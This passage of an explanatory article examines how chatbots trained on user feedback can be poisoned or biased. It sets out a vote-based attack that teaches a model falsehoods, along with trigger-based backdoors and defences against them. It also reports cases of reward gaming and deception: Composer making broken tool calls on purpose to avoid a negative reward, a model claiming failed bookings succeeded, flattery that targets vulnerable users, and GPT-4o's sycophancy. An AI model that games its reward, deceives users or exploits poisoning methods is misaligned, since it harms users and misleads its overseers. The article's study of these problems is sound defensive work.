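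These results come from older models. The SafetyMix classifier had only 128 million parameters and the reward model 400 million. BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion, but was far less capable than today's chatbots. Later research still estimates each person's reliability. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a language model while learning an expertise value for each annotator, using only the labels and the annotators' identities. In simulated tests, these values recovered the annotators' reliability. The paper also notes that fine-tuning pipelines treat all annotations as equally reliable, so weighting people by their record had not become standard practice.

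### Users with little history

An operator can learn little about a user from only a few ratings. Suppose the model disagrees with 20% of an honest user's ratings and 70% of a troll's, and the operator removes anyone when the model disagrees with more than half their ratings. With ten ratings per user, this rule removes 85% of trolls and 0.6% of honest users. With three, it removes 78% of trolls and 10% of honest users. With one, it removes 70% of trolls and 20% of honest users, the same as if the operator had judged each rating separately.

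BlenderBot's users left only two or three ratings per conversation in which they rated anything, which may explain why filtering them helped the reward model so little. A user who never returns after one conversation is as hard to judge as a shopping-site account with one review. The user's other messages provide some evidence, but a troll can write politely and still rate dishonestly.

Trolls can also build a good record on purpose. In the Soft PURR example, a wrong label with an f of 0.2 survives if the user's other labels average more than 0.8. A troll can reach that average by correctly labelling obvious insults as unsafe. Soft PURR gives full credit for these labels, while the Influence Limiter would give almost none because the model already classifies such insults correctly. SafetyMix doesn't show how well its defences would handle such a troll, since its trolls follow fixed patterns.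 Ju and colleagues also left open whether errors would grow or correct themselves if the model repeatedly learned from new conversations.

### Critics who look like trolls

Some people provoke a chatbot to find out where it fails, and their conversations contain many of the failures an operator needs to see. BlenderBot 3 gave inappropriate responses in 2.4% of its replies in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in the others. At those rates, adversarial conversations produced about 62% of its inappropriate replies but only 29% of all its replies. An operator who discarded those conversations would lose most of the examples of what to fix.

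Hostile users also gave useful ratings. In ordinary conversations, paid workers considered 85% of unrated replies good, but only 39% of those that users had marked "off topic". In adversarial conversations, the figures were 77% and 36%, so the mark was nearly as informative. Likes were less informative in both kinds of conversation, and "inappropriate" marks were somewhat less reliable from hostile users. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations may be genuine.

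Their second filter partly allows for this. It excludes good replies from conversations with users who wrote unsafe messages, but keeps the bad ones as examples of what to avoid. One of the filtered datasets they released is stricter and drops a conversation if the user triggered the safety classifier even once. Users wrote an average of about 11 messages per conversation. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, this rule would exclude about 10% of harmless conversations of that length and nearly 40% of those with 50 user messages.

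Filtering can also remove honest disagreement. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compares methods that rank annotators by reliability and remove the lowest-ranked, and reports that this distorts the distribution of labels. One of these methods, MACE, assumes that there is a single true answer and estimates how likely each annotator is to give it, so it may score someone as unreliable for having an unusual but consistent view of what is offensive. An operator can reduce this risk by having people review a sample of the ratings it plans to discard, especially complaints about specific replies.

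## An experiment in which one user's votes changed a language model

The trolls in SafetyMix did their damage by labelling messages falsely. A user of a deployed chatbot can also steer what it says and then vote for that response. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026), by researchers from MIT and IBM, tested whether such a user could teach a model falsehoods that it would then repeat to everyone. The attacker can only write prompts and vote responses up or down, and has no direct access to the training data or the company's computers.

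### Leading the model to a falsehood

Votes reinforce whatever the model said, including things the user led it to say. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one when it appears. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to repeat the false statement and, to a lesser extent, to give it in answer to ordinary questions on the same subject.

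Hillel and colleagues mostly used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that learns from single votes. For a response with a vote v, which is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, training tries to reduce

1 − σ(β × v × (r − z))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and r is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. z measures how far the new model has moved from the old one overall, and β is a constant. An upvote therefore raises r and a downvote lowers it. The formula does not depend on whether the response is true or why the model gave it.

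Asking for a random choice makes the attack efficient. The false statement has to appear often enough for the attacker to vote on it, but if the model always gave it, its probability could not rise further and the vote would barely change the model. In tests, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. At 43%, an attacker needs about 233 attempts to collect 100 votes, or roughly two hours at half a minute each. A filter that compares votes with a reward model's predictions might also fail to flag these votes, since both statements follow the prompt's instructions equally well.

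The experiments used simulated feedback, not a live product. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% came from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. The main results are for Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Large effects on choices, small ones in free writing

In one test, the model had to choose between a statement that an invented animal exists and a statement that it doesn't. Before the attack, it chose the false statement 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question that later users would ask. Guessing would give 50%, so the votes moved the model from almost always rejecting the falsehood to guessing or leaning toward it. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed at about 60%, so a release gate that tests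 only general ability would have let the poisoned model through.

False financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, was easier to teach. The model chose it 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% afterwards. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggested that ordinary feedback did little to counter the attack because that feedback was about other subjects.

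They also trained the model to write code that skips the check on a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. After training, the model chose the insecure version 53% of the time when offered both, and wrote it in 60% of its open-ended answers.

The invented animals and false news hardly appeared in open answers. When the researchers used training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with 10% to 40% poisoned, the model reverted to its earlier answers. When they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the falsehood appeared in 16% of open answers. They suspect that making a model prefer something it can already do, such as writing careless code, is easier than making it accept a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

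Another of their tests suggests a further reason. When they put the false answers directly into the training data as replies to plain questions, the model repeated them in 93% of open answers, so preference tuning can teach a falsehood thoroughly. The voting attack lost most of its effect in open answers, probably because the model learned to prefer the falsehood mainly when choosing between two statements. The multiple-choice test also presents such a choice, so its results probably overstate what ordinary users would see.

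The attack was also much weaker with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses instead of single votes. With the same data, the model chose the falsehood 11% of the time, compared with 65% under KTO, and wrote it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless describe the effects under the two methods as comparable. They call for stronger defences but did not test any.

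An operator could defend against this attack by comparing a response's probability after the full prompt with its probability after the plain question, and giving the vote less weight if the response is much more probable after the full prompt. This would also discount honest votes on role-play or on text that users dictated, but those votes provide little evidence of what the model should tell other people.

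### Why more data doesn't dilute the attack

The 250 poisoned documents in the October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. That attack requires someone who can write entire training documents, not just vote on responses. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger phrase. This second attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. According to a formula they fitted to these results, increasing the data a hundredfold raises the number needed by only about five.

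The number of poisoned examples the attack needs depends on the learning rate. In a training set of 1,000 examples, it needed 90 at the lowest rate and 20 at a rate 16 times as high. An operator can therefore make poisoning harder by lowering the learning rate, but the model then also learns less from each honest example.

The arrival pattern matters as well. Models learn from examples in batches and adjust their weights after each batch. When poisoned examples filled a large part of a batch, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times. A burst that falls into one or two updates may thus do less harm than the same inputs spread over many. If so, a limit on how fast inputs arrive would push attackers to spread them out, which would make the attack more effective.

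### Caps by count and caps by share

The table assumes that 100 examples are enough, as in the test with false financial news. It compares a limit of 1% of the data per source with a limit of 5 examples per account.

| Examples in the training set | Allowed from one source under the 1% rule | Accounts needed to supply 100 examples under the cap of 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 |
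| 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 20 |

In a set of a million examples, the 1% rule allows one source 10,000, which is 100 times what the attack needs. That allowance grows as the system becomes more popular, while the number the attack needs stays about the same. The cap of 5 doesn't grow with the set, but an attacker can get around it with 20 accounts, which cost only $1.60 at the lowest price for phone verification. The cap therefore has to apply to groups of accounts that act alike.

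Under a weekly cap, one account can still contribute 100 examples over time if the operator retrains an old base model on all the data collected so far. If the operator keeps training the current model, the effect of the early examples may fade. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples almost completely removed a backdoor that the model had learned at the start.

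The cap of 5 would discard 195 corrections from a translator who corrects 200 different errors in a small language, whereas the 1% rule would accept them all in a set of 20,000 or more. A better rule might limit how often an account can support the same claim. This would restrict the attacker, whose 100 votes all support one falsehood, but not the translator, whose corrections concern many different words. Few honest users need to vote for the same statement even five times. The operator would have to group votes by meaning, because an attacker can easily reword a claim.

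### The share that counts is within a topic

An attacker's influence on a chatbot depends on their share of the feedback on the attacked topic, because a vote on a recipe, for example, does almost nothing to correct a falsehood about an animal. In a slowly poisoned average, every honest input pulled the estimate back, so the limit on drift depends on the attacker's share of all inputs. This difference explains why these findings seem to contradict that limit.

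The next table assumes 100 poisoned examples added to a million honest ones. The attacker's overall share is 0.01% in every row.

| Honest examples on the attacked topic | Attacker's share within the topic |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

This explains why a fixed number of examples can be enough at any scale. Nobody else uses the attacker's trigger phrase or asks about an invented animal, so those topics stay in the top row no matter how much honest feedback arrives. For a popular topic, honest feedback grows with the number of users and should dilute the attack. Neither study tested this directly, because both added clean data without systematically varying how much of it concerned the attacked topic.

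When Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. A hundred examples is far fewer than the 100,000 general examples that removed the other backdoor, though the two tests used different models and attacks.

Damage to a model's general quality also depends on the overall share, as one would expect if every honest example helps to counter it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was roughly

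C × ε^a

where C and a varied with the model's size and the stage of training. An attacker who wants a chatbot to be worse at everything therefore has to supply a substantial part of its data.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) show how much a trigger phrase helps an attacker. They took 42,537 pairs of responses and reversed the preferences in some of them so that training would favour the harmful response. When the poisoned prompts contained a trigger phrase, the attack worked with 0.5% of the pairs reversed, if those pairs were carefully chosen. Without a trigger, they had to reverse 25% of the pairs, also carefully chosen, to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. The trigger appeared only in the attacker's examples, while the attack without one had to compete with honest preferences about the same kinds of request.

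That 0.5% is about 212 examples, close to the counts that Souly and colleagues found. Because the size of the training set never changed, the experiment can't show whether the effect depended on the number of examples or on their share of the set. The same is true of many earlier studies that reported their results as percentages.

### Honest data that strengthens the attack

More honest feedback on a topic doesn't always help. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael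 and for none of the others.

Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can't tell which of them goes with the German influence and attributes it to the task. The ordinary lists show the task without that influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple statistical model gives the fraction of the behaviour that the trained copy picks up as

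1 ÷ [1 + c ÷ P + c ÷ (a + q × N)]

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. However many clean examples the operator adds, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ P), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of them.

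This weakens one way of checking suspicious feedback. An operator might train a trial model on only the suspicious examples and find no problem, although the same examples would create a backdoor in the full training set. The trial also needs to include ordinary examples of the same kind. Honest data can correct the behaviour if it includes the trigger and shows what the model should do in the situation the attacker has chosen. Clean examples without the trigger may just teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger appears. The effect was weaker or absent when the added data was unrelated to the poisoned task. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models on data they had built themselves.

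### Correcting for wrong labels

Several defences work on the preference data without identifying the attacker. If the operator believes that a fraction e of the labels are wrong, it can replace the usual loss for each pair of responses with

(1 − e) × loss for the given label − e × loss for the opposite label

When errors are random and occur at rate e, they cancel out on average, leaving 1 − 2e times the loss that correct labels would have given. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used a loss of this type to correct for labels flipped deliberately to protect privacy.

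Poisoned labels aren't random, so this correction can fail completely. Suppose the operator sets e to 1%, but an attacker supplies 100 of the 110 labels on one topic. Ordinary training would weight the false answer ten times as heavily as the true one. The correction raises this to about eleven times, so the model learns the falsehood slightly faster. To prevent this, the operator would need to estimate e for each topic, which requires knowing which topic the attacker has targeted.

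### Removing the most influential examples

A cap counts all examples equally, but some change a model far more than others. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, the attacker picked the pairs where a cleanly trained model most strongly preferred the better response, then reversed them. 212 of these pairs did as much harm as about 1,700 random ones, with GPT-4 rating the harmfulness of the resulting models' responses at 3.42 and 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. An ordinary user could hardly do this, because it requires the training data and a trained model. The most influential pairs also differed between models. A standard filter that looks for outliers in a model's internal representations did not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

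Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, turned influence into a defence. For simple models that score each response by its features, they calculated how much a reversed label could affect training:

impact = β × distance between the two responses' features

A pair's impact doesn't depend on which response the label favours, so the operator can calculate it without knowing whether the user labelled the pair honestly. The Trim-K method removes the K pairs with the highest impact before training. Another version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

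The researchers reversed 48,000 of 160,000 preferences from Reddit and measured the distance between the resulting model and one trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the highest impact, Trim-K reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. The benefit was much smaller when the attacker picked pairs to push the model toward a particular target. In that case, Trim-K reduced the distance from 0.130 to 0.118 when both models also had a penalty for moving far from their starting point.

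The method discards K pairs whether or not anyone has tampered with them. With smaller attacks, losing that data and adding the penalty could do more harm than the attack. The operator also has to guess K, and the mathematical guarantee fails if the attacker reverses more than K labels. The method might also miss the voting attack, because a true and a false statement about the same animal can have very similar features, and so can two programs that differ by a single setting. Trim-K would then keep those pairs because their impact looks low.

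### Privacy methods that bound each user's effect

Differential privacy limits what one person can change, so it might also limit poisoning. Zhang and colleagues protect all of a user's preference labels together. If one user's labels change, the probability of any outcome of training can rise to at most

e^ε × its previous probability + δ

where e is about 2.718, ε sets the strictness and δ is a small allowance, here 0.00001. Smaller values of ε give more protection.

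Their method works as follows:

1. It selects a random group of users and averages the training signal from each user's ratings, so someone with 50 ratings has no more say than someone with five.
2. It checks whether most of the users' averages lie close together, and stops training if they don't.
3. It removes users whose averages are close to fewer than half of the others, and keeps those close to at least two thirds. Users in between have a chance of being kept that rises with the number of similar users.
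4. It averages the remaining signals, adds random noise, and updates the reward model.

The noise makes training much less effective. In a test with 1,800 simulated users who each rated 50 pairs of summaries, GPT-4 compared summaries from the trained model, based on Gemma-2-2B, with summaries from the version it had started from. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries 63% of the time with ε at 8 but only 39% of the time with ε at 3, where training on the feedback had made the model worse. Removing outliers may also exclude honest people with unusual preferences.

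Zhang and colleagues did not test poisoning, and the guarantee offers little protection against it at ε = 8, the setting that worked. At that setting e^ε is about 2,981, so one user could in principle raise the probability of a bad outcome from 0.01% to about 30%. At ε = 3 the limit is about 0.2%, but training did harm at that setting. These are worst cases, and one user's real effect may be far smaller.

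The guarantee has two further gaps against the voting attack. It covers changes to a user's labels but treats the prompts and responses as fixed, whereas this attacker also writes the prompts. It also protects against only one account at a time. If an attacker controls several accounts, ε is multiplied by their number. Twenty accounts at ε = 3 have a combined ε of 60, which allows practically any outcome.

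## GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer: honest feedback that misled

The vote-poisoning experiment needed a dishonest user, but models at OpenAI and Cursor have also developed bad behavior while learning from honest ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The rollout finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly.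 On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In the last stage of training, GPT-4o writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

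A small example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by

0.2 − 0.6 × w

It therefore wins if clicks have less than a third of the weight. Two changes that each move 20% of the weight to users' approval would each pass if tested separately, but together they raise w to 40%, and training then favours flattery.

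### Why the tests approved it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The small group seemed to like the new version.

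The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

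The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. If people click thumbs up too readily when a chatbot praises them, training on those clicks makes the model praise them more, and the A/B test then shows an improvement. At least some of the evidence for a release decision needs to come from measures that the model wasn't trained to improve.

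OpenAI responded by making behaviour problems a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers may notice more than ordinary users, but if they only click thumbs up or down, their feedback can have the same bias.

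### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how extreme the effects of training on approval can be. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on the reactions of users played by language models. In each round, the model talked to thousands of these simulated users, then learned from the conversations they had rated especially well or badly. The training method was KTO, as in the vote-poisoning experiment.

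The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in four settings:

- People told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked it when the chatbot supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- Customers asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. They disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
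- People asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- People asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned them.

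Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged harm only in their conversations. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test would probably have missed the problem too, since 98% of users would have noticed nothing and the rest would have liked the harmful replies.

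The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of person instead of a phrase. It also fits the earlier finding that influence depends on the share of feedback within a topic, because the vulnerable users made up 2% of the population but supplied nearly all the feedback on how to answer people like themselves.

Two defences worked badly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests, however, so operators who relied on those scores would have concluded that the defence had worked. The second defence used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to talking customers out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter was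 worse at recognising this tactic as harmful.

The users were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward, so the experiments can't show how many real users would approve of such behaviour. They do show that a model can learn it even when very few users approve.

### When honest users share a bias

Caps, source diversity and account history help an operator learn what most honest people think, but in the GPT-4o case the operator already had a fairly accurate picture of what people liked. A per-account cap, for example, has no effect if everyone votes only once.

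More voters don't help either. Suppose 70% of users like an honest answer and 80% like a flattering one. With 100 votes on each, the typical random error in the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the operator might not be sure which answer is more popular. With a million votes on each, the error falls to 0.06 points, so the operator is certain that the flattering answer is more popular, but its ten-point advantage stays the same.

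Requiring agreement among voters who usually disagree, as Community Notes does, would have been no better. People of every political persuasion enjoy praise, so this method would rate a flattering answer as exceptionally helpful.

Using account history can even make the bias worse. If most users reward flattery, the few who mark it down will often disagree with the reward model, so a filter like the one for BlenderBot 3x would discard the ratings that could have corrected the bias. The Influence Limiter would have a similar problem, because its raters earn influence by predicting what the target will like.

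Having someone other than the user judge the answer may help. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. A stranger has no reason to enjoy praise for somebody else's poem. Williams and colleagues noted that the model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. But a stranger may not know what the user needed, and has to read what may be a private conversation. Paid raters also have many of the same general weaknesses as users, which a model can exploit.

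### Later ratings and outside standards

Users may correct some of these judgments with time. Someone who enjoys being told to quit a job may feel differently after a month without pay. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not publish the new weights or explain how it measured satisfaction.

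OpenAI also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are easy to count, but they are weak evidence against sycophancy, since a chatbot that flatters people may also bring them back. Asking users later whether specific advice had worked would be more informative, though it would cover fewer people, and those who had stopped using the product might not answer at all.

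An operator can also measure the unwanted behaviour directly. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results, where lower scores are better:

| Model | Sycophancy score on prepared conversations |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. This large improvement came from judging the responses instead of asking whether people liked them. OpenAI does not say whether the grader that supplied the reward also measured sycophancy in these tests. If it did, the results may partly reflect how well the model learned to satisfy the grader.

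Experts can set the standard where users are poor judges. For an update in October 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. It reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour.

The problem remains unsolved. Experts told Fortune (2025) that it had no easy fix, and that fully solving it would require companies to substantially change how they develop and train models. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should contradict users when it has good reason to.

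### Cursor's loop

Coding gives users a better basis for judging a model, because they can run the code. Cursor first used their reactions to train Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

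0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting something only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures describe the same use, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so nearly all the benefit came from showing users fewer bad ones.

Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks. It retrains Composer on users' reactions in a cycle of about five hours. Before releasing each new version, Cursor checks for significant losses of ability with tests that include its own CursorBench.

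In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The first two measures resemble the reactions that Composer learns from, so this test shares some of the weakness of OpenAI's test. But users judge more carefully when they keep an edit than when they click thumbs up, particularly if the code has to work.

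In their post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues do not mention weighting feedback by account. The problems they describe would have occurred even if every account had been honest and perfectly weighted, because the fault lay in how Cursor converted reactions into rewards.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no negative reward.

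The table shows why this worked, using invented rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure. It counts a discarded example as 0 because it has no effect on training.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as failure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Discarding broken calls can seem cautious, but it gave the model an incentive to make them when success was unlikely, because a discarded call was better for it than an honest attempt. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples, as in the last column. An operator who filters out suspicious feedback could create the same kind of incentive if the model can influence which conversations the filter removes.

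The other problem came from the part of the reward based on edits. Composer learned that it could avoid penalties by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but it never scored worse than attempting a risky edit, so Composer edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, editing rates would have dropped sharply.

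Tab's reward is also zero when the model suggests nothing, so the model can avoid a penalty by doing nothing, which is what Cursor wanted. A programmer loses little without a suggestion from Tab, but someone who asks Composer to fix a bug needs it fixed, so a reward of zero for inaction may not suit Composer.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar side effect with simulated users. Some training tasks required an agent to ask for missing information, and it began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Its developers reduced this by penalising needless follow-up questions and clarifications given instead of answers.

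### Whether fast updates are safer

Jackson and colleagues argue that a short cycle makes training more reliable. Their method estimates how to improve a model from the results of its own actions. Data from an older version reflect choices that the current one might no longer make. Training on such data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even when the data come from the current version, users' reactions are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

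They also argue that cheating is easier to detect with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Programmers who want their work done are less forgiving, so each attempt to game the reward effectively becomes a bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it leads by definition to a better model.

The argument about matching data is sound, but it concerns the accuracy of training, not the quality of the feedback. A model trained on perfectly matched but biased votes will still learn the bias. The claim about users is also more convincing for programmers, who will complain when their code fails, than for people seeking advice, who may be delighted by flattery. The condition about the reward is the difficult one, since the GPT-4o clicks did capture what users wanted when they clicked.

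A short cycle also gives people less time to notice a mistake before the model builds on it. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. Cursor could release 14 versions in that time. But Cursor can also release a correction within hours, so a fault that someone notices quickly does less damage.

Gradual faults are more dangerous. Suppose each new version edits 1% less often than the one before, and the release gate allows changes that small. At one update every five hours, the editing rate would fall by 29% in a week and by 76% in a month, even though every version passed. Composer's drift toward questions was apparently gradual, since versions with the habit passed the gate and Cursor found it later by monitoring the model in use. As with slow poisoning, comparing each version with a much older one would help.

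Short cycles also make it hard to train on later ratings. A user's opinion after a month would be about a version of Composer more than 140 updates old. An operator could still use late ratings to check the reward. If responses that scored well at first turn out badly a month later, the reward needs changing, even though the old responses no longer suit the training method.

### What a rollback leaves behind

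OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because a single release introduced the fault and the previous version was still available. A fault that builds up over many small updates has no clear starting point.

Restoring a model also doesn't clean the data that the faulty version has produced. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward for that personality happened to favour metaphors involving goblins and other creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

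The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's explanation is that a behaviour rewarded in one condition can spread to others, and that developers then reuse some of the model's responses as training examples. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it acquired the habit anyway.

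This reward did not come from users' votes, but a habit that users reward could spread in the same way. After a rollback, the operator would need to find the faulty version's responses and remove them from the data for later models. That is much easier if the provenance record includes which version produced each response and which account rated it.

### Learning from follow-up messages

Other researchers train models using people's follow-up messages, which can explain what was wrong with a response. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that randomly chosen real conversations were usable for this, but less helpful than the same number selected to be rich in complaints and requests for correction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points from the selected set and 1.4 from the random one. Its score on a set of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, rose from 14.0 to 15.5 with the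 selected conversations but fell to 13.4 with the random ones.

They also examined follow-ups unrelated to the previous response. If a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second message barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. But a false complaint is relevant to the response, so the model can still learn from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the method with hostile users, and they acknowledge that it can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

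In another test, they trained Qwen3-4B on replies from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, a judge with the same preferences chose the trained model's answers over the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed too. Adapting this quickly is useful in a model that serves one person, but in a shared model it would give a persistent user a great deal of influence unless the operator limited it.

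*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combined customers' follow-up messages with a later outcome, what they bought, using conversations with a shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com. One stage of training rewarded the model for ranking the purchased product highly. Another used customers' criticisms and further requirements, and discarded messages that only changed the subject. The table shows how often each model ranked the purchased product first, and how often its revised response resolved the problem that the customer's next message revealed.

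| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Problem resolved |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
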